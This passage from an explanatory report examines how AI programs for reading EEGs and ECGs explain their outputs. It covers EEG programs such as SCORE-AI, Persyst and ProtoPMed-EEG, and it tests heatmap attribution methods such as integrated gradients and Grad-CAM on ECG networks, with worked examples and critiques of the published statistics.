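EEG readers can also consider how many suspicious waves a recording contains. *Spike count and morphology in the classification of epileptiform discharges* proposes calling an EEG definitely epileptiform if it has one very typical discharge, two moderately typical ones, or seven less distinct ones, so a single doubtful wave would not be enough.

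### A wicket spike, judged by the criteria

Wicket spikes are harmless, arch-shaped waves over the temporal lobes. Gélisse and colleagues think readers probably misinterpret them more than any other benign variant. The spikes usually appear in bursts during drowsiness and sleep, but sometimes one occurs alone and looks like an epileptiform discharge. Long recordings give readers and programs more chances to misread them. One study found wicket spikes in 0.037% of 35,249 standard EEGs, and another found them in 15% of 1,163 patients who had recordings of one to eight days.

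Suppose the woman who fainted on the train has a single wicket spike over the left temporal lobe while drowsy. It lasts 100 milliseconds, and the waves around it last about 200.

| Criterion | What the tracing shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed peak, two or three phases | A pointed peak, but a single arch on one side of the baseline | No |
| Different duration from the background | Half as long as the surrounding waves | Yes |
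| Asymmetry | Rises and falls equally steeply | No |
| Slow after-wave | None | No |
| Disrupted background | The drowsy rhythm continues unchanged | No |
| Source in the brain | The voltage map fits a source in the temporal lobe | Yes |

The wicket spike meets two of the six criteria, so it is not epileptiform. A hurried reader who notices only the pointed peak might count the first criterion as met too, but three would still be too few. Drowsiness also produces slow waves, and if one happens to follow the wicket spike, the reader may mistake it for the after-wave, count a fourth criterion, and call the wicket spike epileptiform.

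A program could make the same mistake. If it reports only "focal epileptiform, 88%" and marks where the wave occurs, the neurologist has to judge the wave from scratch. Adding "pointed peak, short duration, slow after-wave, source in the brain" would let the neurologist check each claim. Similar slow waves before the wicket spike would show that the supposed after-wave is part of the background. Without the after-wave, at most three criteria remain, so the neurologist can reject the label.

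But a list of features could also mislead. On many displays, each trace shows the voltage difference between two neighbouring electrodes, and the traces on either side of a voltage peak swing in opposite directions. Gélisse and colleagues warn that readers often take this "phase reversal" as a sign of epilepsy, when it shows only where the signal is strongest. Wicket spikes produce it too, so a program that gave "phase reversal over the left temporal lobe" as a reason could encourage a false diagnosis even though it described the tracing correctly.

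The best evidence may also be elsewhere in the recording. Gélisse and colleagues advise readers to compare an isolated wave with the bursts in the same EEG. A wave with the same shape as the sharpest waves in a burst of wicket spikes is probably a wicket spike too. None of the six criteria covers this comparison, so a useful output would also have to list the times of similar waves. If the woman was awake throughout the recording, she may need another during sleep, when wicket spikes are easier to recognise.

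For some waveforms, even a complete and accurate list would not establish whether they indicate epilepsy. The 6-Hz spike-and-slow-wave, for example, has a slow after-wave by definition. Gélisse and colleagues say it is unclear whether this pattern is a normal variant or a sign of generalised epilepsy, and that readers must interpret it in light of the patient's history. They would regard it as normal in a person who has simply fainted.

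### What SCORE-AI reports

SCORE-AI is a neural network that reads an entire routine EEG. Tveit and colleagues trained it on 30,493 recordings that 17 experts had annotated (*Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It classifies a recording as normal or abnormal, and sorts abnormalities into four types: focal or generalised epileptiform activity, and focal or diffuse abnormalities of other kinds, such as unusually slow waves. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* reports that SCORE-AI also uses the patient's age and sex, and describes it as a way to provide readings where experts are scarce.

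The AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across types. The Hospitalist reports 0.91 for focal epileptiform activity, the type a misread wicket spike would suggest. These figures measure agreement with experts, who may overread EEGs themselves.

A smaller test used video-EEG diagnoses instead. It included 30 patients with epilepsy and 30 with other attacks, all of whom had sharp waveforms on a 20-minute EEG. NeurologyLive reports that SCORE-AI had a specificity of 90% (three false positives among the 30 patients without epilepsy), compared with 73.3% (eight false positives) for the majority opinion of three experts. SCORE-AI missed four of the 30 patients with epilepsy.

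Three older programs did much worse on the same recordings, with specificities between 3% and 63%. SCORE-AI's advantage over experts is only five patients, and Tveit and colleagues describe its accuracy as similar to that of experts. If the advantage held up in larger groups, it would support London's case for relying on tested accuracy.

A later test covered 104 patients, half of them with normal EEGs. MDedge reports that SCORE-AI was 92% accurate and the experts 94%, and that the program did equally well with or without normal variants in the EEG. This is encouraging for patients with wicket spikes, although a sample of 104 patients cannot include many examples of each variant.

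The Norwegian company Holberg EEG developed the technology into a commercial program called autoSCORE. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared version 2.0 in April 2025. According to Innolitics, which publishes a copy of the clearance documents, the program marks where it finds an abnormality on the EEG and labels each marker with one of the four types and a probability. For recordings of up to four hours, it also gives probabilities for the whole recording. For longer ones, it counts the segments of two to four hours that contain each type. It does not detect seizures or offer a diagnosis, and the physician must review the EEG independently.

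The markers show the neurologist where to look, which a bare label does not. They would count as level 1, localization, on the six-level scale that the Utrecht researchers proposed for ECG software. They do not show which of the IFCN's criteria a wave meets.

The company tested version 2.0 on 80 long recordings, with the consensus of three experts as the standard. The program identified abnormal recordings with 91% accuracy, but its accuracy for focal epileptiform activity was 79%. Only 56% of its individual markers for such activity were correct, and a neurologist would have to reject the rest without being told what the program had found suspicious. Markers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct, so the neurologist could at least treat low-probability markers with more doubt.

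HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates EEG Analysis and Flags Clinically Relevant Abnormalities* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Natus added autoSCORE to its established EEG software in July 2026. The addition puts these markers in front of more EEG readers.

### A spike detector in routine use

Most tests of EEG programs use recordings that researchers have selected, often with many discharges. Cook, Auwal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software*, instead ran the commercial program Persyst 15 on 484 routine EEGs from a hospital in Liverpool. Physicians had reported discharges in 53 of them. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

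| Persyst setting | Flagged, of 53 EEGs with discharges | Flagged, of 431 EEGs without | Flags that were correct | EEGs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 57 | 30% | 403 |
| Medium (default) | 43 | 173 | 20% | 268 |
| High | 52 | 307 | 14% | 125 |

At the default setting, physicians found no discharges in four out of five flagged recordings. Cook and colleagues warn that this could encourage overreading and false diagnoses. Persyst's method is proprietary, so clinicians cannot find out how it reached a result, and the researchers suggest that this may further reduce clinicians' trust in it.

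The program's default setting did not flag 268 of the 484 EEGs, and 96.3% of those had no discharges. The same researchers therefore consider the program good at ruling out discharges and suggest that people might not need to review some EEGs. But 89% of all the recordings had no discharges, and if the hospital had skipped those 268, it would have missed discharges in 10 of the 53 patients who had them. The high setting would have missed only one patient, but would have left 359 recordings to review.

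The Liverpool flags were judged against the hospital's own reports, so some of the "false" ones may have been real discharges that people overlooked. A physiologist first described each EEG, and a senior clinician then reviewed it. The physiologists reported discharges in 62 recordings. The senior clinicians rejected nine of these, usually because the waves were interference, were normal sleep patterns or did not meet the criteria, and they added none. They could see the physiologists' reports, so the two readings were not independent, but the review shows how a check against explicit criteria can remove false positives before a diagnosis.

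Cook and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which experts reviewed the waves that an earlier version of Persyst had marked on 60 EEGs, half of them from people with epilepsy. The program alone flagged all 30 patients with epilepsy and 29 of the 30 without. After expert review, only one false positive remained, but the number of patients with epilepsy correctly identified fell from 30 to 23. Experts can therefore correct a very unreliable program by looking at the waves it marks, but they also reject some true discharges. General neurologists, who read many of the EEGs in ordinary practice, might correct fewer of the program's errors.

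## A seizure classifier that shows similar past EEGs

Physicians order routine EEGs, like those in Liverpool, to look for signs of epilepsy between attacks. In intensive care, they use EEG to detect seizures as they happen. Many of these seizures cause no convulsions, and the patient is often already unconscious, so nobody at the bedside notices a change. Shiau, Desrochers and colleagues estimate in *Inter Rater Agreement for Identification of Electrographic Seizures and Periodic Discharges* that about 90% of seizures in critically ill patients show up only on continuous EEG monitoring.

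ProtoPMed-EEG is a neural network that classifies EEG patterns and shows similar EEGs from past patients to support each label. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues describe how they built the network and tested it with eight medical professionals. Rudin is one of the developers, and the network follows her advice to build the explanation into the model.

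### Seizures that only the EEG reveals

About 20% of severely ill patients who are monitored with EEG because they are confused or unconscious have seizures. Barnett and colleagues write that every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. The two studies they cite, one of critically ill children and one of patients with bleeding around the brain, found associations, so part of that risk may come from the brain injury that caused the seizures.

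Nearly 40% of monitored patients have EEG patterns that resemble seizures without clearly being seizures. Like seizures, these patterns may harm the brain if they last, so physicians must decide whether to treat them. Treatment can range from ordinary antiseizure drugs to a continuous infusion of anaesthetic, so a false detection can harm the patient, as can a missed seizure.

ProtoPMed-EEG assigns each recording to one of six categories:

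| Category | What the EEG shows |
|---|---|
| Seizure | A rhythmic pattern that typically changes in speed, shape or location |
| Lateralised periodic discharges | Sharp waves at nearly regular intervals, mainly on one side of the head |
| Generalised periodic discharges | The same kind of waves on both sides |
| Lateralised rhythmic delta activity | Slow waves, no more than about four a second, repeating without a gap, mainly on one side |
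| Generalised rhythmic delta activity | The same kind of slow waves on both sides |
| Other | Anything else, including a normal EEG |

The borders between these categories are not sharp. Many neurologists believe that the patterns lie on a continuum with seizures, and *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* notes that they can be hard to tell apart without other clinical information. Barnett and colleagues also consider lateralised discharges worse at two a second than at one a second, although both get the same label.

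Experts often disagree about the category. For the dataset behind ProtoPMed-EEG, 124 raters from 18 centres labelled ten-second stretches of EEG, and two raters chose the same category only 52% of the time on average. Random guessing among six equally common categories would produce about 17% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement, was 42%.

The developers treated the category with the most votes as correct. Individual raters chose that category 65% of the time on average. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* questions whether a majority vote is a true standard, since electrodes implanted in the right part of the brain might give a different answer.

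### From a recording to a probability

The preprint of the study, *An Interpretable Machine Learning System to Identify EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), sets out the calculation in detail. The program starts with 50 seconds of EEG and takes four steps:

1. A feature extractor, made of neural network layers, turns each ten-second stretch into 255 numbers. The five stretches together give 1,275 numbers.
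2. The program compares these numbers with those of 45 prototypes, which are real EEGs from past patients. It treats each set of numbers as an arrow in a space of 1,275 dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight that links the prototype to a category. Adding up the results gives one score per category.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

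The similarity in the second step is the cosine of the angle. For a new EEG *x* and a prototype *p*, the formula is

similarity = (*x* · *p*) / (length of *x* × length of *p*)

The top line of the formula multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The formula then divides by the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

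Of the 45 prototypes, 30 represent a single category, with five per category. The other 15 each represent a pair of categories, such as seizure and lateralised periodic discharges. If a new EEG resembles one of these, the scores for both categories rise, which suits a pattern that experts would place between the two.

The program learns the prototypes and the weights during training. Training adjusts the program to place each EEG close to a prototype of the right category and far from those of other categories. A prototype learned this way is only a list of numbers and may not match any real recording, so the program regularly replaces each one with the nearest real EEG from a pool of 10,641 recordings, each with at least 20 expert votes. Physicians can then view the prototype as an ordinary tracing and see how the experts voted on it.

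Suppose that a man is unconscious after a brain haemorrhage, and his EEG shows sharp waves over the left side. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the program has only three prototypes, one for each of three categories, and that each has a weight of 5 for its own category and 0 for the others:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
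| Seizure | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 72% |
| Periodic discharges | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 26% |
| Other | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2% |

The program calculates the last column by dividing each number in the previous column by that column's sum, 76.3. It reports a seizure with a probability of 72% and shows the seizure prototype beside the man's EEG. The real model also scales the similarities by a constant and uses negative weights, which lower a category's score when the EEG resembles another category's prototype.

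A physician can compare the two tracings. If the waves in the prototype speed up and spread while the man's stay the same for the whole 50 seconds, the physician has a reason to doubt the match. If the similarity to the seizure prototype were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the classifier would give seizure and periodic discharges 48% each.

### What the match explains

ProtoPMed-EEG calculates its label from the similarities and weights, so displaying those numbers shows how the program reached that label. If the developers removed the seizure prototype in the example, the program could no longer report a seizure based on that match.

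But the full calculation uses all 45 prototypes, and the program's standard screen shows three. On one screen that Barnett and colleagues published, the three nearest prototypes contributed these amounts to the score:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second nearest | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third nearest | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

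Of the three prototypes shown on the screen, the least similar contributed the most because it had the largest weight. A physician who checked only the nearest match would miss that contribution and those of the 42 prototypes not shown.

The weights also affect how confident the program appears. If every weight in the three-prototype example were 10 instead of 5, the probability of a seizure would rise from 72% to 88%, even though the man's EEG would be no more similar to the prototype. On the published screen, one EEG had ten expert votes for lateralised periodic discharges and eight for seizure, and the network gave the discharges a probability of 97%. A physician who saw only that percentage would not know that the experts were almost evenly split.

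The match also doesn't show what makes two EEGs similar. The man's EEG and the prototype might share the speed, height or location of their waves, or muscle noise at the forehead. All of these enter the 1,275 numbers through the feature extractor, which is a black box. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps are interpretable, and that clinicians must infer how much weight the program gives to qualities such as wave height and the distance between peaks.

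Kingery (2024) writes in Duke University's announcement, *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, that the algorithm also points to the brainwave patterns it used, so that a professional can agree or disagree that they are there. That would be closer to the named features the Kyoto cardiologists asked for, but the limitation the developers acknowledge suggests that users get less. They can see that two tracings look alike, but the program does not state the features they share, such as "sharp waves over the left side, two a second".

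To check whether the program places similar EEGs near each other, the developers looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each test recording. On average, 71% of the neighbours had the same category as the recording, compared with 65% for an earlier network without prototypes. For seizures, the shares were 31% and 23%, so most of the EEGs that the program places closest to a seizure are not seizures. A high share is harder to reach for seizures because they were rare in this dataset.

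### Accuracy compared with a black box

*Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier network, SPaRCNet. It sorts EEGs into the same six categories, but its output includes no explanation. Brandon Westover, a neurologist who helped develop both networks, said in BIDMC's *Computer Program Identified Seizures with Expert-Accuracy, Researchers Demonstrate* (2023) that SPaRCNet classifies EEGs at least as well as neurologists with subspecialty training. ProtoPMed-EEG uses SPaRCNet's feature extractor, with further training.

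The comparison uses AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve). AUPRC is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold falls and the program finds more of the true cases. Unlike AUROC, it drops when a category is rare.

| Category | AUROC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUROC, SPaRCNet | AUPRC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUPRC, SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
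| Lateralised periodic discharges | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Generalised periodic discharges | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Lateralised rhythmic delta activity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Generalised rhythmic delta activity | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

ProtoPMed-EEG equals or beats SPaRCNet in every row. But its AUPRC of 0.25 for seizures means that, averaged over the thresholds, only about a quarter of its seizure labels were correct. An intensive care unit that used it as a seizure alarm on similar recordings would get many false alarms.

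Barnett and colleagues call the advantage statistically significant and write that it held when they resampled the data by patient, but the results in the preprint's appendix are weaker. The test set had 35,740 samples from only 761 patients, about 47 each, and samples from one patient tend to look alike. When they repeatedly drew new sets of patients at random, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUROC in 77% of the draws and the higher AUROC for seizures in 70%. Statisticians usually want at least 95%. The AUPRC results were stronger, at 94% overall and 87% for seizures, but still below 95%.

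ProtoPMed-EEG also received 50 seconds of EEG at a time, while SPaRCNet received 10. A seizure is easier to recognise when its changes over time are visible, so the longer input may explain some of ProtoPMed-EEG's advantage.

The evidence that ProtoPMed-EEG is more accurate than the black box is therefore modest, but there is better evidence that it is not noticeably less accurate, which is enough for Rudin's argument. Whether the same is true of ECG models has to be judged from separate measurements.

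The developers then tested their network on 1,500 new samples from 327 intensive care patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital, labeled by ten experts. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and the average AUPRC from 0.74 to 0.61. About 60% of the new samples were in the category "other", compared with 22% of the original ones. The appendix describes resampling to match the mix of categories in the two datasets, so the mix probably doesn't explain the drop, but the new patients and the smaller group of raters might. These results are for ProtoPMed-EEG alone, so they don't show how SPaRCNet would have performed at the second hospital. Both hospitals are in Boston, and a more distant one could differ more.

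### Eight users and 100 EEGs

To test whether the program helps people, Barnett and colleagues invited 13 medical professionals, eight of whom finished the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician, and physicians in fields such as neurology, stroke and dermatology. None was an EEG expert. The program is partly meant for non-experts, who might have to decide at night whether to call a neurologist.

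After basic training, each user sorted the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart, once with the program's help and once without. The researchers randomly assigned each user to get help in the first or second session. In the session with help, the screen showed the new EEG, one similar prototype, and a bar chart of the program's probabilities for the six categories.

Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and every user improved. Users recognised more of the seizures (65%, up from 45%) and mistook fewer generalised periodic discharges for seizures (10%, down from 22%). They still failed to recognise about a third of the seizures, although the share of seizures they called "other" fell from 25% to 13%.

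Practice could have inflated the result, since five of the eight users had the help in their second session. The individual scores in the preprint's appendix make it possible to check:

| Order of the sessions | Users | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help first | 5 | 46% | 73% | 27 points |
| With help first | 3 | 49% | 69% | 20 points |

If practice added the same amount in both groups, it accounts for three or four points and the help accounts for 23 or 24. The groups are tiny, but practice can't explain most of the gain.

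Barnett and colleagues write that all eight users improved significantly, but only seven of those results would remain significant under a two-sided test. They used a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of improvement. The user who gained least went from 56% to 67%, with a p-value of 0.043. A two-sided test would double that to 0.086, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Users took longer with help, averaging 32 seconds per EEG compared with 25 without it. The times varied widely, so the seven-second difference is a rough estimate. The manuscript by Barnett and colleagues gives the times as 32 ± 33 and 25 ± 39 seconds, but the journal's version prints a dash in place of each plus-minus sign, which makes them look like ranges.

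### Why the gain can't be credited to the prototypes

Users saw the prediction and the explanation together, and no group saw the prediction alone. A user could ignore the prototype and copy the category with the tallest bar.

Copying the program's answers could account for the whole gain. Suppose the program alone was right on 80 of the 100 EEGs. Users who followed it on a random 73% of the EEGs and used their own judgement for the rest would reach an accuracy of 71% (0.73 × 80 + 0.27 × 47) without looking at a prototype. The 80 is an assumption, but two users reached 80% and 82% with the program's help, far above any user's accuracy alone.

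Average agreement between pairs of users also rose, from 47% to 62%. People who see the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is right, so this figure doesn't separate the two effects either.

Comments in the preprint's appendix suggest that the bar chart mattered. One user wrote, "It is useful to have the probabilities". Another criticized the part of the program meant to explain its answers, writing that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". These few comments are weak evidence.

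According to Kingery, the users also did better than people who used a similar black-box program in a previous study, which the announcement doesn't name. Differences between the two studies' users and EEGs could explain this result even if the prototypes were useless. A fair test would randomly assign users to see the bar chart with or without the prototype, and compare how often each group followed the program when it was wrong. Other researchers have run experiments like this on physicians using different software.

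The choice of EEGs also limits the result. The researchers picked samples on which experts largely agreed, so that each had a clear right answer. This left out the doubtful EEGs for which physicians most need help, and for which the developers designed the prototypes that stand for two categories. The program is probably also more accurate on clear examples. The 100 EEGs were divided equally among the six categories, but seizures are much rarer in a real unit, so a larger share of the program's seizure labels would be false there.

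Nobody used the program to treat a patient in this study. Kingery's estimate that it could help save thousands of lives a year therefore rests on assumptions about what physicians would do with better labels and how much their patients would benefit.

The developers' claims became more cautious between the preprint and the journal article. In the preprint, Barnett and colleagues suggested that the system could reduce reliance on human experts for sorting EEGs. In the journal article, they proposed using it to assist a neurologist, to stand in until one is available, or to help staff decide whether to consult one. Both versions report the same main accuracy figures.

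### Do the matches look alike to experts?

A prototype can help a physician check a label only if the physician can see the resemblance. Several of the same researchers tested this with a later model for epileptiform discharges in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025). Five EEG readers, four of them board-certified neurologists, viewed 100 one-second EEGs that contained clear discharges. For each one, the readers ranked four other EEGs by how similar they looked, without knowing how the researchers had chosen those four.

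| How the researchers chose the EEG | Share of rankings in which it came first |
|---|---|
| By the new model, ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% |
| By Deep kNN, an existing method that also searches for near neighbours | 37.0% |
| At random, from EEGs with the same label | 10.4% |
| By an ordinary prototype model | 5.2% |

The ordinary prototype model did worse than chance at finding similar EEGs. Experts chose a random EEG with the same label as more similar twice as often as they chose the model's match. The model's labels were about 80% accurate, and it calculated them from these matches, so the explanation was faithful, even though it was of little use to the people reading it.

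This model read one second of signal, compared with 50 for ProtoPMed-EEG, and looked for a different pattern, so its poor result may not apply to ProtoPMed-EEG. But both models belong to the same family and compare every new EEG with a limited set of learned prototypes. In the appendix to the ProtoPMed-EEG paper, Barnett and colleagues write that with too few prototypes, users will not see the similarity between a new EEG and the prototype shown. They chose 45, and one of their users asked for a more diverse set.

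ProtoEEG-kNN avoids the limit by comparing each new EEG with all 12,411 EEGs in its training set. Each training EEG has a label, which is the share of eight experts who saw a discharge in it. The program finds the ten most similar EEGs and averages their labels. If six of them are labelled 100% and four are labelled 50%, it reports 80%. A graded score suits this task because the experts were not unanimous on 81% of the samples.

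The new model also uses a more explicit measure of similarity. It combines the learned features with three measurements that people chose: the range of the voltage, its variance and the mix of frequencies. It compares each channel (one trace on the display) separately and gives more weight to channels that appear to contain a discharge. The screen shows these weights, so a neurologist can see which part of the head counted most. An earlier version, which Tang, Willard and colleagues (2023) presented in *ProtoEEGNet*, mixed all channels together and could not show this.

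ProtoEEG-kNN was 81% accurate, compared with 77% for SpikeNet, the black-box network that supplied its feature extractor. When Tang and colleagues removed the channel weights and the three measurements, accuracy barely changed and the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.876 to 0.885. They report that the matches looked much less alike, but they illustrate this with examples and did not ask the experts to rank the reduced versions. If they are right, developers who check only accuracy would not notice that the explanations had worsened.

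Tang and colleagues have not yet tested their model on patients from other hospitals. Their experts judged only which EEGs looked alike, so it remains unknown whether a better match would help a neurologist reject a false discharge.

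## Twelve heatmap methods tested on ECG networks

ProtoPMed-EEG compares each EEG with stored examples, but most ECG networks don't work this way, and developers usually explain their labels with heatmaps instead. Arends and colleagues tested twelve common heatmap methods on the Utrecht networks. The methods measure different things, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how the main ones work.

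### How a heatmap is computed

Many heatmaps start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score changes as the voltage at one point changes and everything else stays the same. If the gradient at a point is 3, raising the voltage there by 0.01 units raises the score by about 0.03. A computer can calculate the gradients for all points at once by working backwards through the network's layers. Researchers call a map of these gradients a saliency map.

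Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each point by the voltage there, so a point gets a high value only if the network is sensitive to it and the signal there is far from zero.

Both methods fail when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, a small change in the input doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the map shows no importance for the one input that produced the score. An ECG network might behave this way when the beats are so irregular that slightly more or less irregularity doesn't change the score.

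Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the recording with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For a photograph this could be a black image, and for an ECG a flat line. The method moves from the baseline to the recording in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

contribution of point *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* at *b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)] d*α*

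Here *x* is the recording, *b* is the baseline, *F* is the network's score, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recording. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral. The contributions of all points add up to the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's. In the example of the levelled-off score, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole score.

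### Three explanations of the same score

Suppose a program calculates a score for atrial fibrillation by multiplying two measurements, the irregularity of the beats and the absence of P waves. A patient with an irregularity of 2 and a P-wave absence of 3 has a score of 6. The baseline for both measurements is zero.

| Method | Irregularity | P-wave absence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
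| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The gradients show how a small change in each input would affect the score. One more unit of irregularity would raise the score by 3, and one more unit of P-wave absence would raise it by 2. Irregularity has the larger gradient because the program multiplies it by the larger number, so the larger gradient doesn't mean that irregularity contributed more to the score.

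Gradient × input gives 6 for each measurement. In this example, the score would also fall by 6 if either measurement dropped to zero, because the score is their product. Each measurement gets credit for the whole score, so the credits add up to twice the score.

Integrated gradients divides the score equally between irregularity and P-wave absence. Along the path from zero, the gradient for irregularity rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, which gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for P-wave absence rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.

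All three calculations are correct, and a different baseline would produce a fourth answer. If the comparison is a person with equally irregular beats but clear P waves, as in sinus arrhythmia, the baseline is 2 for irregularity and 0 for P-wave absence. Integrated gradients gives 0 to irregularity and 6 to P-wave absence, because only the P waves differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar product and conclude that both answers are valid for their baselines. They recommend always reporting the baseline and other assumptions with the map. A physician who sees only a coloured ECG can't tell which comparison the colours represent.

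### Highlighting a wave that isn't there

The program in the example multiplies two named measurements, but an ECG network receives only voltages. In atrial fibrillation the P wave is missing, so gradient × input multiplies the gradient there by a voltage close to zero. Integrated gradients does the same if the baseline is a flat line. Both methods therefore give that stretch almost no importance, however much the network relied on it. Sarpong and Commey describe the same fault in images, where using a zero baseline confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". An average normal beat might be a better baseline for this arrhythmia, because the input would then differ from the baseline where the P wave is missing.

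Grad-CAM has a different difficulty with missing waves. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for networks that slide small filters over a photograph, as the Utrecht networks do along an ECG. Each filter produces a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps of the last such layer and combines them:

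heatmap = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

*A*₁ is the first feature map, and *w*₁ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that map. The method sets negative results to zero because its developers wanted to show only what supports the label.

Suppose one filter responds to P waves and lowers the score for atrial fibrillation, so its weight is negative. The formula removes the filter's negative contribution when P waves are present, and the filter doesn't respond when they are absent, so it adds nothing to the atrial fibrillation heatmap in either case. The heatmap can highlight the missing wave only if another filter responds to the flat stretch itself.

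Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The Utrecht networks halve the length of the signal every two layers. After five halvings, a beat of 500 points would have about 16 positions left, each covering 64 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond P wave would cover only about two of them.

### Ninety networks and twelve methods

Arends and colleagues trained 90 networks, ten for each of the nine diagnoses. The ten networks for each diagnosis had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. The test set contained 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients, and 88 of the ECGs showed atrial fibrillation. The researchers kept the test set small because producing a heatmap takes far more computation than producing a diagnosis, but they still produced more than 1.5 million heatmaps.

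| What the methods measure | Methods |
|---|---|
| How sensitive the score is to a small change at each point | Saliency, SmoothGrad |
| The same, multiplied by the signal | Gradient × input |
| Each point's share of the difference from a baseline | Integrated gradients, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP, Shapley sampling |
| Which signals inside the network support the label | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM |

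SmoothGrad adds random noise to the recording many times and averages the resulting gradients, which removes much of the speckle from a saliency map. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values at each layer.

### Agreement between methods

For each ECG, the researchers calculated the correlation between the maps from every pair of methods. A correlation of 1 means two maps have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated.

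Correlations between the groups of methods were all low. Within the baseline group, they ranged from 0.34 for DeepLiftSHAP to 0.96 for the closely related GradientSHAP and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. Among the methods based on the network's internal signals, most correlations were below 0.10, and the highest was 0.37.

Low agreement between groups is not evidence of error, as the multiplication example shows. Arends and colleagues use these correlations only to measure how similar the methods are. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the network from a disagreement only if the methods make the same assumptions, such as which baseline to use. Differences within a group are harder to justify, because those methods are meant to measure roughly the same thing.

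Agreement between methods can also mislead. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) applied six methods to a network for detecting atrial fibrillation, using one ECG. Saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM all highlighted the P-wave region, while integrated gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM highlighted other parts. They take the agreement among the first four as a sign that the network relies on the P wave, but those methods all use gradients from the same network, so their results are not independent evidence. One ECG is also weak evidence, especially since the larger Utrecht study found little agreement between saliency maps and Grad-CAM.

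### Agreement between equally accurate networks

In the second test, Arends and colleagues compared networks by applying each method to the ten networks for each diagnosis and measuring how similar the maps were. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65, which means that one map accounted for 17% to 42% of the variation in another (the correlation squared). SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82, and guided Grad-CAM the least at 0.29.

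Even for sinus rhythm, where few parts of the beat should matter, the average was only 0.57. The averages for individual diagnoses ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. The paper also gives an overall average of 0.52, which is inconsistent with that range because it falls below it.

A hospital could therefore install a retrained version of its software and get the same diagnoses with noticeably different heatmaps. A physician who had learned what the old heatmaps usually looked like would have to learn the new ones.

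The ten Utrecht networks' maps could differ and still be faithful, because the networks may have relied on different features. One might have used the P wave and another the small, rapid waves that sometimes replace it. Rudin's argument that many different models can fit the same data equally well makes this plausible. The researchers see the differences as a failure of the methods, because two networks that compute the same function should have the same map. But Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed that requirement, apply it only to networks whose outputs are equal for every possible input. The Utrecht networks had similar accuracy, which is a much weaker condition. The test shows that heatmaps are a poor way to discover which features of an ECG indicate a disease, but not whether any particular map is faithful.

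### Random weights and disturbed signals

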